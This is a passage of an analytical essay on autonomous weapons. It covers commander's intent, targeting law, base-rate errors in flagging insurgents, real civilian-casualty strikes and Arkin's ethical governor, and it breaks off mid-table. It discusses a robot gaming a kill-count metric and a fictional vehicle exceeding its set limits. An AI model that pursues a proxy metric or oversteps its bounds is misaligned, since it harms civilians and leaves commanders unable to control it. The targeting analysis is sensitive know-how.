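American commanders in Vietnam had no front line to measure progress by, so they counted enemy dead. They hoped the body count would show how close they were to the crossover point, when the enemy would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them. The count soon became a goal in itself. Officers whose careers depended on a high number had reason to exaggerate it and to record dead civilians as guerrillas. Units also had reason to hunt for kills instead of protecting villages, and a battalion could report more deaths every month while the hamlets around it grew more hostile.

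A robot ordered to stop people from planting bombs could go wrong in the same way if the company judged it by how few of them got away, because the surest way to shoot them all is to shoot everyone who digs.

The robot might instead serve the company's purpose while undermining that of the wider campaign. Shooting three real bomb-layers would protect the morning patrol, but the government may, for example, want the cooperation of the dead men's clan. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, warn of AI systems whose results are "tactically effective but strategically or ethically unacceptable."

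American doctrine tries to connect the levels of command by requiring each commander's intent to fit within the intent two levels up. A platoon leader therefore works from the battalion commander's intent. But the government sets its political aims far above the battalion, and several headquarters restate them briefly before they reach a platoon. Those short restatements could easily omit a point about one clan.

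Intent can also change after the machine has gone out. Suppose the robot loses its radio link in the morning. At noon, the village elders begin talks with the local insurgent commander, and the government promises that its forces won't shoot near the village until the talks end. At one o'clock that night, the robot still has its old instructions. Even a shot that hits a bomb-layer could now end the talks, though it would have served the intent the night before and the camera picture would be the same on both nights.

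Browne and Bailey use a similar example, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive into) that has to respect a cease-fire. A human sentry who has lost contact might at least notice that something is going on, perhaps because men from both sides are drinking tea outside the elders' house. The robot would detect that only if someone had thought to build in the ability.

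### When the campaign reverses the answer

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how accounting for the wider campaign can reverse a decision that looks right from the roadside. The calculation doesn't determine whether a shot would be lawful, which has to be decided first.

Let *p* be the probability that the three diggers are hostile. If they are, shooting them brings a benefit *B* = 10 by stopping the bomb. If they are farmers, shooting them brings a cost *C* = 30. *S* is the damage that any shooting near this village does to the campaign, whoever dies. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected value of firing is then

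*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *S*

which is greater than zero only if

*p* > (*C* + *S*) ÷ (*B* + *C*)

When *S* is 0, the threshold is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. When *S* is 5, it rises to 35 ÷ 40, or 0.875. If the robot's software correctly puts *p* at 0.8, firing is worth +2 when *S* is 0 and −3 when *S* is 5, so the right decision changes from fire to hold even though the scene in front of the camera is the same.

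At *p* = 0.8, firing becomes a mistake once *S* exceeds 2. An error of 2 in *S* from misjudging village politics matters as much as an error of five percentage points in identifying the diggers. If *S* is more than 10, as it might be on the night of the talks, the threshold rises above 1, and firing would be a mistake even if everyone were certain that the three were planting a bomb.

Firing and doing nothing are also not the only options. The soldiers could keep watching in the hope of seeing something decisive, such as a detonator wire or water running into a field. Suppose this would settle the matter half the time, and otherwise the diggers would leave first. Or the soldiers could let the diggers go, hold back the patrol and send engineers at daybreak. Suppose the engineers would find 90% of bombs, at a cost of 2 for the delay and the danger to them. With *p* at 0.8, the expected values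 are:

| Option | *S* = 0 | *S* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire now | 2 | −3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Keep watching, and fire only if certain | 4 | 2 |
| Let them go and send engineers | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Sending engineers is the best choice at either value of *S*. With that option available, firing at once is best only if *p* is above about 0.90 when *S* is 0, and never when *S* is 5. A robot that can only shoot or hold its fire might therefore do the original calculation correctly and still choose badly.

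This lets the bomb-layers escape, and they may be back next week. If stopping them tonight is worth another 5 points, firing can again be the best choice when *S* is 5, but only if *p* is above about 0.92.

### Who could set S

Someone would have to choose *S*. The sergeant knows the village but may not have heard about the talks, and the officials who arranged the talks have never seen the ditch. The right value would also vary by village and from week to week. A brigade headquarters could issue a value for each village every morning, but it would find little basis for those values in the research on Vietnam and Afghanistan.

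Another approach is to ask a commander for the threshold and calculate *S* from it. If a colonel doesn't want the robot to fire below *p* = 0.9, then with the same *B* and *C* his *S* is 0.9 × 40 − 30 = 6. Economists often infer people's values from their choices in this way. But a colonel asked the same question about ten villages may give answers that are hard to reconcile, and it may be unclear whether he is worrying about the village, the law or his career.

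It is also doubtful that soldiers' lives, farmers' lives and a village's trust belong on one scale. The best argument for using one is that commanders already trade these things against each other whenever they send out a patrol, whether or not they write down the rate.

Some philosophers argue instead that a person can choose between two things without an exact rate of exchange between them. Suppose the colonel has no preference between a plan that makes the road safer and a plan that keeps the village friendlier. If the plans were worth exactly the same to him, adding one repaired culvert to the road plan should make him choose it. If he still has no preference, the plans were not equal in value to him, and no single value of *S* describes how he compares them.

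Using a range would probably be more honest. If the colonel's answers put *S* somewhere between 1 and 8, the threshold lies between 0.775 and 0.95. The robot could hold its fire below that range, count a shot as consistent with the intent only above it, and refer anything in between to a person. At *p* = 0.8 it would have to ask by radio, which works only if someone responds.

### Limits, rehearsals and delegated purpose

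Three published proposals describe ways for a commander to convey intent without expressing it as a number. They differ mainly in how much they leave the machine to interpret.

In *No One at the Controls*, Thurnher (2012), an Army lawyer, argued that the law would permit fully autonomous targeting in most circumstances, but that prudent commanders should add operating limits that leave the weapon little discretion. They would program the rules of engagement into the weapon and update them quickly, or recall a weapon that can't be updated in the field. They would favour places where few civilians are at risk, such as under the sea or in Korea's demilitarised zone. They would also set a ceiling on expected civilian harm, above which the weapon must request guidance.

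At the roadside, *p* = 0.8 leaves a 20% chance that all three diggers are farmers, so the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.6. With a ceiling of 0.5 the robot would have to ask, and with a ceiling of 1 it could fire. Neither ceiling accounts for *S*. A recall order would deal with the start of the talks, if it reached the robot.

Thurnher considered armed robots less appropriate in counterinsurgency, where the authority to shoot someone depends more often on what that person does than on whether they belong to a declared enemy force.

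Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposed that commanders think through a mission beforehand and record their thinking in an *advance control directive*. The idea is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would work through simulated scenarios with lawyers, engineers and other specialists, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow them. The commander would then sign a directive listing the authorised missions and their limits, along with the commander's goals, risk preferences and values. In the field, the machine would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive.

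This could convey much more than a ceiling on deaths. A commander who had rehearsed a case of night digging in the irrigation season might instruct the robot to switch on a light and report. But rehearsal helps only with events that somebody imagined. Devitt acknowledges that care directives have a poor record in medicine, because a patient's condition can change quickly and discussing every possibility in enough depth is very hard.

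Devitt replies that machines are easier to restrict than people. Commanders might be able to plan adequately for a few functions, and the machine could not depart from the plan or go beyond the actions they had authorised. But in mission command, that rigidity would be a fault. Devitt also recalls the Battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

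Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a more ambitious idea, in which the commander would give the machine a purpose and some bounds, and the machine would work out how to achieve the purpose, as a human subordinate does. They examined six principles of mission command and concluded that five can apply to machines, some only in a limited form. The exception is mutual trust, because a vehicle can't trust its commander, even if the commander has confidence in it.

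One illustration is a fictional unmanned vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree then blocks the route, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway because the commander wanted above all to save the soldier. The commander approves the decision on learning of it.

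Mission command exists to allow this sort of departure from orders. But the story can't show that a real machine would manage it, because the vehicle's behavior was scripted. The case is also fairly easy, since the vehicle can measure its travel time, its exposure and the soldier's vital signs, and it carries no weapon. An armed robot that exceeded its limits when the radio failed might kill three farmers.

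The only departure from orders that a commander could reasonably allow a weapon is to hold its fire when the orders permit a shot. Soldiers would sometimes die as a result. The Pentagon's directive similarly requires a weapon to stop or seek further input if it can't complete an engagement consistently with its commander's and operator's intentions.

| Proposal | What the commander supplies | What happens in an unforeseen case | What it was tested on |
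|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits (Thurnher) | Rules, permitted places, a ceiling on civilian harm | The weapon stays within its limits or asks | Nothing; it is a legal argument |
| Advance control directive (Devitt) | Rehearsed scenarios, authorised actions, goals and values | The machine can't go beyond the authorised actions | Nothing; it is a proposed method |
| Meaningful human command (Hepworth and colleagues) | A purpose, an end state and bounds | The machine improvises to serve the purpose | Nothing; the example is fictional and unarmed |

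Devitt describes a war-gaming tool that corrupts sensor readings and delays messages, which could make rehearsals more realistic. Other researchers built the tool, though, and they were not testing a directive.

The most ambitious of these ideas would be hard to test even with a real vehicle. According to Hepworth and colleagues, researchers use questionnaires and scales to measure how well people understand a machine, but a machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined." In their story, the vehicle repeats its mission back to the commander, as a soldier would. This helps catch mishearing, but a system can repeat its mission correctly and still act on it badly.

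### Alignment as a form of readiness

Browne and Bailey approach the problem from the position of equipment buyers, who must decide when a system is ready for use. The Pentagon grades new technology by Technology Readiness Level, from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in operations). Browne and Bailey object that an AI system can reach level 7 (a prototype in an operational environment) and still fail when it meets something outside its training data.

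They would therefore add five criteria for AI, and a system would have to meet a minimum standard on each before deployment. The first is *alignment*, which they define as the degree to which a system's objectives, behaviour and outputs are consistent with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders set. The other four cover test evidence, oversight, data and the people who will use the system.

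This definition requires a weapon to follow the commander's intent, as well as be reliable, before it is fielded, but the definition is hard to apply. Browne and Bailey suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing showed that it violated none of certain constraints. They concede that complete assurance is arguably impossible and that somebody has to judge how much alignment is enough. Such testing should catch a drone that ignores a cease-fire, but it could easily miss a robot that shot three real bomb-layers, within its permitted area and rules, the night before their clan was due to meet the governor.

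## Deciding who may be attacked

The roadside calculation assumed that the robot's software could correctly estimate a 0.8 probability that the three diggers were hostile. A correct estimate would be very hard to get in practice, because hostility depends on what group people belong to or what they intend, which a camera can't record directly.

### Tanks and insurgents

In a war, an enemy tank is a lawful target because of what it is. Software can largely distinguish it from civilian objects by recognising its shape, heat or engine noise, although the attacker must still consider who is nearby. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, calls this object recognition and adds that a weapon that detects heavy engines by their sound could still mistakenly attack a bulldozer.

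An insurgent has no distinctive shape for software to recognize. He is a lawful target because of his role in an armed group or because of something he is doing now, and both can look like ordinary life. In a civil war, farmers may carry the same rifles as fighters. Software can learn to label a man with a rifle, but whether he is an insurgent depends on his dealings with other people, and the rifle is weak evidence of those.

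### When a civilian becomes a target

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they directly participate in hostilities, and no treaty defines direct participation. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published its own interpretation, *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, which is influential but not binding. Under this interpretation, an act must meet three criteria at once to count as direct participation.

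The *threshold of harm* requires the act to be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy things, that the law protects. *Direct causation* requires this harm to result directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains this as harm caused "in one step". *Belligerent nexus* requires the act to be specifically designed to cause this harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

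Burying a bomb in the path of a patrol meets all three tests, even if the bomb never goes off, while clearing a ditch meets none of them. Selling the bombers food fails the test of direct causation. A villager who knows about the bomb and refuses to tell the soldiers isn't participating either, whatever his motives, because the ICRC does not count a failure to help as harm.

Some acts that do qualify are hard to recognize. The ICRC's experts discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops were sheltering so that she could tell the attackers where the troops were. They thought her case depended on how important her information was to the attack, which video of her looking through a window would not have shown.

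These criteria apply to acts. The ICRC has a separate test for members of an armed group, whom the enemy may attack at any time. A member is someone with a *continuous combat function*, meaning a lasting role in preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. A trained recruit qualifies before his first attack. Recruiters, financiers and people who make weapons outside any specific operation do not qualify, so they remain civilians unless they also fight.

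Critics find the ICRC's approach too generous to insurgents. It allows attacks on an army's uniformed cook but not on an insurgent group's cook. A villager outside any group who lays a bomb every month regains his protection from attack between bombs. The ICRC replies mainly that, on a day when nobody is fighting, soldiers can't reliably tell which civilians have fought repeatedly and intend to do so again, and that guessing would lead them to kill the wrong people.

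The United States takes a broader view of who may be attacked. In its *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon treats people who are formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group much as it treats enemy soldiers, so a supporting role does not necessarily protect them. It also rejects the "revolving door," under which a repeat attacker would regain protection between attacks. Since a revision in July 2023, however, American commanders must presume a person is a civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

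A programmer would have to choose between these views. A man who makes bombs in a workshop is probably a target under the American view and a civilian under the ICRC's, even though the workshop may be a lawful target. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller quote the roboticist Noel Sharkey's complaint that the law has no "adequate definition of a civilian that we can translate into machine code."

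### Status, conduct and self-defence

An attack based on *status* requires evidence that the target belongs to the armed group. This evidence usually comes from informants, intercepted calls or captured records, and has little to do with what the target is doing at the time of the attack. An attack based on *conduct* requires evidence of what the target is doing at that moment. Force in *self-defence* responds to a hostile act, such as gunfire, or to hostile intent, which American rules of engagement define as the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" doesn't have to mean immediate, so self-defence can justify force in a wide range of situations.

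The three grounds lead to different conclusions in the roadside case. If an intercepted call has identified the diggers as members of a bomb-laying cell, the law may permit an attack even if they are only clearing a ditch tonight. Without that information, the robot would need good evidence that they are burying a bomb. Self-defence is the weakest ground, because the patrol won't arrive for several hours and engineers could get there first.

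According to CNA (2018), a research centre that works for the U.S. Navy, American forces in Afghanistan nevertheless relied heavily on self-defence because they found it so hard to identify fighters positively. On 1 July 2002, the crew of an AC-130 gunship saw gunfire from the ground and attacked a group in Deh Rawud that turned out to be a wedding party.

### Twenty insurgents among two thousand adults

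Positive identification requires reasonable certainty, which has no agreed percentage. A calculation with percentages still shows how a machine that seems accurate can be wrong about most of the people it picks out.

Suppose that a district has 2,000 adults, of whom 20 are insurgents, and that software scores every adult, as Israel's Lavender program reportedly did in Gaza. If the software detects 90% of insurgents and clears 95% of civilians, it flags 18 insurgents and 99 of the 1,980 civilians. Only about 15% of the 117 people flagged are insurgents.

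Detecting more insurgents would hardly help. If the software found all 20, the share of flagged people who were insurgents would rise only to 17%. To raise that share to 90%, the software could flag only two civilians along with the 18 insurgents, so it would have to clear about 99.9% of civilians. That rate would also be hard to prove, because the software would have to clear about 3,000 civilians in a row before testers could be 95% confident that it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of them.

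The calculation uses Bayes's rule, as the hamlet grading program in Vietnam did. It is easier to follow in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (chance of flagging an insurgent ÷ chance of flagging a civilian)

The odds that a man is an insurgent start at 20 to 1,980, or 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which gives 18 to 99. A second piece of evidence of the same quality would multiply them by 18 again only if it is independent, meaning that a civilian wrongly flagged by the first source is no more likely than any other civilian to be wrongly flagged by the second. An informant who knows the man and hasn't seen the video may be independent. A second camera usually isn't, because a hoe that looks like a rifle on one camera may well look like a rifle on the other. The table assumes that a second camera repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes about civilians and confirms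 all 18 insurgents.

| Evidence required before flagging | Insurgents flagged | Civilians flagged | Share who are insurgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | 18 | 99 | 15% |
| Two cameras that share most mistakes | 18 | 79 | 19% |
| Two independent sources | 16 | 5 | 77% |
| Three independent sources | 15 | fewer than 1 | 98% |

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) lists many things modern sensors can measure, including an object's shape, speed and material, the sounds around it and its radio emissions. Combining these measurements would help to identify a vehicle, but for people the benefit depends on whether the sensors observe different facts. A thermal camera, a daylight camera and a radar may all correctly detect that a man is carrying a long metal tool without establishing whether he may be attacked.

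The share of diggers who are insurgents matters as much as the sensor. If half of the people who dig beside this road at night are insurgents, a flag from the software makes it 95% likely that a flagged digger is hostile. If farmers are clearing their channels this week and only one digger in twenty is an insurgent, the same flag makes it 49% likely. For a flag to indicate an 80% likelihood, about 18% of the diggers would have to be insurgents. The sergeant and the interpreter are most likely to know the actual share.

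If an army sent armed drones after everyone flagged, the 99 civilians could count as collateral damage or as wrongly chosen targets. Wood considers a drone that commanders send into an enemy headquarters, expecting it to shoot three to five civilians because it mistakes things like mops for rifles. A bomb would kill everyone inside, usually including five to ten civilians. Wood argues that using the drone doesn't violate distinction, because the commander directs the attack at the headquarters and the drone harms fewer civilians than the bomb. The argument is much weaker in the district, where there is no headquarters and the army would be aiming at individual people, about 85% of them civilians.

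### Hard cases

For conflicts like this, Wood advises that a machine that can't tell fighters from civilians should hold its fire until someone uses a weapon against soldiers or civilians, since even a civilian is a lawful target while doing that. The software then has to determine whether a person is armed and whether he is directing the weapon at someone it must protect. Wood thinks object recognition can determine both.

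Waiting for someone to fire would usually protect a shepherd who carries a rifle against wolves and thieves, because the machine wouldn't shoot him just for being armed. But suppose he fires at a wolf just as a patrol comes up the slope behind it. He has fired towards soldiers, but his shot lacks the belligerent nexus that would make him a target. The machine might mistake it for an attack. A soldier might too, but might also notice the wolf.

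Waiting for someone to point a weapon would also spare people digging by the road, even if they were laying a bomb, because a bomb-layer never has to point a weapon at anyone. Wood accepts that object recognition has trouble identifying bomb-layers and lookouts, and that a cautious program would treat them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. A clear view of an artillery shell going into the hole might be enough, but without that view the patrol's safety would depend on the engineers.

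A fighter whose wounds leave him unable to defend himself is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, and nobody may attack him, though a wounded man who is still shooting remains a target. An attacker's legal duties depend on the information reasonably available to him, so a soldier clearing a trench must meet a higher standard than a pilot passing over it at speed. Wood argues that a machine's duties would likewise vary with its sensors and its distance from the fighting. This seems to reward armies for buying worse sensors, but Wood replies that a weapon's limits never excuse a bad attack and instead help determine where a commander may use it. By that standard, a commander might have to keep a weapon out of a village if it can't distinguish a dying man from one lying in ambush.

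Surrender looks easier to recognise, because a fighter has to express it clearly, for instance by putting down his weapon and raising his hands. Attackers don't have to guess his intentions. Wood cites claims that some South Korean sentry guns can already recognise such signs. The difficulty comes afterwards, because the man keeps his protection only if he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape, and a robot on a hill can't take him prisoner. If he stands with his hands up for twenty minutes and then walks home, it is unclear whether he is escaping. A fighter may also never know that there is a machine to surrender to.

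Critics of autonomous weapons say that a fighter who hides his weapon and poses as a civilian would easily fool a machine. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that fighters have fooled soldiers this way for centuries, and that banning a weapon because the trick works on it would encourage the trick. This is a fair argument against a ban, but copies of the same software tend to share the same weaknesses. An insurgent who learns that he can hide a rifle from one robot in a bundle of firewood may be able to hide it from every robot running that software.

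### Uruzgan, February 2010

Early on 21 February 2010, an American Special Forces team flew into western Uruzgan province with Afghan soldiers and police to search the village of Khod. While waiting for daylight, the team received intelligence that insurgents were going to attack. A Predator then spotted two SUVs driving south towards the team, and the Americans assumed they belonged to the enemy.

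According to CNA, the Predator's crew followed the vehicles for about three and a half hours, during which a pickup truck joined them. The convoy changed direction several times and stopped so that the passengers could pray. By the end it had moved away to about 12 kilometres from the team. Image analysts watching the same video at another site told the crew that they could see children. The analysts had no direct link to the ground force, which never learned of their report. The crew generally gave the ground force a more threatening account than the analysts had written.

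Commanders concluded that the convoy was bringing fighters to reinforce the insurgents at Khod, according to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*. Helicopters destroyed the vehicles with Hellfire missiles and fired rockets at the people who ran. The pilots stopped when they noticed brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that some of the people were women. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* reports that everyone in the vehicles was a civilian.

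Major General Timothy McHale led the investigation. He found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also criticised two command posts for failing to analyse the crew's information for the ground commander. Both waited about 12 hours to report the likely civilian deaths. The special operations headquarters at first refused to report them, although the drone's video showed women and children, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

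A direct message from the analysts to the ground commander would probably have done more good than a sharper camera. A sharper camera might have shown the women sooner, and the pilots did stop once they saw the clothes, but the analysts had already seen children, and anyone following the convoy could tell that it was driving away. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, uses the operation to challenge military powers' common claim that humanitarian law is enough to protect civilians.

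### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, American forces were leaving Kabul and expecting another attack. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Intelligence suggested that the next attackers might use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city.

Drones followed one such car for about eight hours after it stopped at a place that analysts had linked to the local branch of Islamic State. The surveillance team saw the driver make several stops, handle a bag and load containers, and believed he was preparing an attack. When the car pulled into a courtyard near the airport, the strike commander ordered a Hellfire missile strike. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers had most likely held water.

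Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, presented his review that November. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, but he thought a person could easily have missed the child at the time. Among other things, he recommended improving the checks for civilians before a strike.

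Better sensing might well have saved the children. Software can search every frame for small figures while the team watches the car, and an alert two minutes before launch would have left time to stop. It is less clear what would have saved Ahmadi. The camera showed the car, the bag and the containers correctly, but the team misinterpreted them. Each new stop seemed to strengthen the case only because the team already suspected him. In terms of the earlier calculation, the team treated correlated evidence as independent.

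### Signature strikes

A *signature strike* is an attack on people whose names the attacker doesn't know but whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with militants. A *personality strike* targets a particular known person. The United States has carried out both kinds in Pakistan and Yemen.

Some patterns of behaviour are good grounds for an attack even when the people involved have not been identified. Men firing a mortar at a base, for example, are participating directly in hostilities. Critics object to weaker patterns, such as armed men gathering at a house in an insurgent area, because in many places a wedding or a meeting of elders would look the same. The ICRC requires that membership of an armed group be judged by a person's function, not by family ties or loose affiliation. A researcher described the pattern of strikes in Mali as "guilt by location", which is even further from that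 standard.

Signature strikes also make it hard to learn from mistakes. An attacker who didn't know the targets' identities before the strike may never learn them. American officials reportedly used to count men of military age killed in a strike zone as combatants unless later intelligence cleared them. Under that rule, a strike on the wrong men usually goes into the records as a success. Software trained on those records would learn to repeat the mistake, and its accuracy would be high when measured against them.

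### Whether machines would do better than frightened soldiers

People make many of these mistakes because they are tired, overloaded or afraid. In CNA's analysis, about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. (Trabucco and Heller repeat the figure as nearly half of *all* civilian casualties in the war, which is a much larger claim.) Soldiers misidentify tanks too. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed.

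On 15 May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province, Afghanistan, saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week, at least once from near that spot. None of the people wore a woman's headscarf, and one seemed to have a weapon on their back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four others, aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and using their headscarves to carry it.

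Trabucco and Heller think that a machine might eventually do better in such a case because it would not be afraid or short of sleep. They also cite experiments in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. The roboticist Ronald Arkin similarly argues that a robot has no life to protect and can therefore keep watching when a soldier would shoot. This is probably the best argument for machines, because many of the hard cases become easier to judge after watching for longer. It applies less well when the robot is guarding people who need protection immediately.

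A machine may well assume hostility merely because it expects to find the enemy, although Trabucco and Heller also claim that it would not. A week of attacks had made hostile fighters more likely on that ridge, and software that disregarded the attacks would ignore useful information. The soldiers' mistake may have been to see a sickle as a rifle because they expected fighters, and then to count the rifle as new evidence of hostility. Software can make the same mistake if its training data mostly show insurgents in such places.

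Machines also have a mixed record. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they believed was descending to attack, though the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air-defence system classified an American Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the system to operating mode without checking the track, and seconds later it fired and killed the pilot.

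Opponents reply that identifying a person requires a judgement about meaning and purpose, which better sensors don't supply. The ICRC, quoted by Trabucco and Heller, holds that protecting civilians requires people who know the context to make difficult assessments of conduct, intent and causation. Trabucco and Heller answer that soldiers may be no better at this, and that armies could restrict machines to unquestionably lawful targets.

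Both sides seem to be right about different cases. With a good enough picture, what the girls in Kunar were doing looks different from fortifying a position, so a machine could plausibly have saved them. The movements of the three people at the roadside fit both explanations. Even a perfect camera would show only two men and a boy digging a hole, and someone would still have to find out why they were digging.

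Trabucco and Heller want researchers to compare soldiers and machines task by task. No public test from 2025 or 2026 seems to do this with fighters and civilians who dress alike, at realistic distances and with realistic numbers of each. Trabucco and Heller's most concrete figure for recognising weapons is for PatScan, a security system that reportedly identifies the type of weapon someone carries through a doorway or turnstile with nearly 95% accuracy. Recognising a weapon on a ridge is much harder, and in a district where many shepherds are armed, carrying a rifle doesn't show that someone is an insurgent.

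CNA has better evidence for a less ambitious use of machines. From 2009, coalition forces in Afghanistan spent more time learning what normal life looked like in a place before they operated there, and made other changes to their planning and training. The civilian casualties they caused fell over time, and their missions did not appear to suffer. CNA suggests using machine learning to improve this analysis of normal life. A robot that had monitored the same ditch for an irrigation season could compare tonight's digging with a hundred other nights, though someone would still have to update it if the farmers' turns to take water had changed this week.

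## Writing the decision to fire as explicit rules

Even if the company found out who was digging, its robot would still need a way to decide whether to fire. One approach is for people to write the law and the rules of engagement into software line by line. Anyone could then read the rules before a mission and check afterwards which of them had allowed or blocked a shot. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology set out the best-known design of this kind in a 2007 technical report. Communications of the ACM reported that he had a three-year, $300,000 grant from the U.S. Army Research Office, and that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use his system.

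### Arkin's design

A robot's control program takes in sensor data and proposes an action. Arkin put an *ethical governor* between that program and the weapon, naming it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe it in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2016) as largely a bolt-on component. Arkin's group described its aim as "an artificial conscience" on its project page, the Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, but the governor mainly restrains the control program. When the program proposes a shot, the governor lets it through, replaces it with a permissible action, or blocks it and reports the reason to the operator.

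Each rule is a short record with a type (prohibition or obligation), a legal or military source, a description in plain English, a switch that turns the rule on or off, and a logical condition that the software can test. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, while obligations to fire come only from the rules of engagement. Arkin told Robohub that the logic doesn't have to be deep because the rules are so explicit in many cases.

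The governor's test amounts to this:

fire only if *D* and not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or …) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or …) and *P*

*D* means the software has identified the target with enough certainty. Each *F* is the condition of a prohibition, each *O* is the condition of an obligation to fire, and *P* means the force would be proportionate. A single prohibition can therefore block a shot, and every shot requires at least one obligation. Arkin required an obligation because he didn't think legal permission alone was enough to justify a killing. His robot therefore needs a stronger reason to shoot than a soldier does, and it has less freedom to hold back once that reason exists.

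In *Governing Lethal Behavior*, Arkin and Briggs (2010) list three other components alongside the governor. One of these, *ethical behavioural control*, would build limits into the control program itself so that it never proposes a forbidden shot. This part of the design was still preliminary.

The *ethical adaptor* changes the robot's behaviour after unexpected harm. Arkin, who tried it in simulation, based it on a psychological model in which guilt is a quantity that rises and falls. If a strike does much more damage than the software predicted, the guilt value rises, and above certain levels the robot can no longer use its more destructive weapons. IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, an article from a technology-ethics institute, objects that such software can work only after harm has occurred. That is true, though it might still protect civilians from later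 strikes. In a counterinsurgency, the bigger difficulty is finding out about the harm in time.

The *responsibility advisor* is a series of screens that the operator goes through before a mission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan partly built one version, described in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009). The operator logs in, enters the date of the last training course, and picks a mission that a commander has already approved. The advisor then displays each obligation to fire, along with news reports of similar cases, and each prohibition that has changed since the training. The operator has to accept these one at a time, then type a name to take responsibility.

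Arkin and colleagues tried out the advisor on two cases, one of which resembles the road outside the village. In a video, an Apache helicopter crew fires on three insurgents planting a roadside bomb, killing two and wounding one. The pilot is then told to kill the wounded man. The advisor correctly displayed the rules that protect prisoners and the wounded. But the user was one of the experimenters playing a novice, so the trial showed only that the right text appeared. Experiments on whether the advisor makes operators follow the rules more closely were still under way. It may not, because operators may click past the text without reading it, as people do with software licences.

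### A funeral in a cemetery

In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. Arkin's group rebuilt the event as a simulation, in which a drone flies a fixed route and may attack enemy gatherings, small convoys and tanks inside two "kill zones". A cemetery lies inside one of the zones. The governor handles the encounter as follows:

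1. The drone detects enemy fighters gathered in the cemetery, and its control program proposes an attack. For the demonstration, the program proposes attacking every enemy it identifies, so that the governor has something to stop.
2. The governor turns the sensor data and the map into true-or-false statements. The target is identified, it is inside a kill zone, it is a gathering of fighters, and it is near a cultural landmark.
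3. The governor retrieves the active rules and checks the prohibitions first. One of them applies when a target is identified and near a cultural landmark. Both are true, so the governor blocks the attack.
4. The drone continues along its route, and its planning software receives the name of the rule that stopped the attack.

The simulated drone did what the real commanders had done. However, the rule's plain-English description forbids attacks on cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science, while its logical condition forbids attacks on anyone *near* such property, which is much broader. Insurgents who learned of this could avoid attack by meeting beside a shrine. The translation into code had changed the rule, and checking that the code ran correctly would not have revealed the change. Arkin and colleagues recognise the general danger. They would hold both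 the author of the rules and the person who translates them for the machine responsible for mistakes, and they note that badly worded rules of engagement have contributed to soldiers' deaths and to violations of the law.

The governor also blocked the attack under its rule about cultural landmarks, which has little to do with the campaign. A commander might spare a funeral mainly because the dead man's relatives are there and the whole district would remember the bombing. If the same mourners had still been a kilometre from the cemetery, the rule would not have protected them.

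The researchers supplied the simulation with nearly everything that is hard to get in a real war, including correct labels for the fighters and correct positions for the cemetery and other buildings. They made up the figures for the weapons. Arkin and colleagues state that they assume accurate identification, which they considered beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expect machines to surpass people eventually because computers are faster and can combine more sensors and viewpoints. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, but the scenarios tested only whether the software drew the right conclusion from true statements, not whether it could recognise a fighter, notice a child behind a wall, or cope with a cemetery missing from the map.

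### The diggers and the governor

Suppose the company's lawyer and an engineer give the robot by the road these four rules:

| Purpose | Type | Condition |
|---|---|---|
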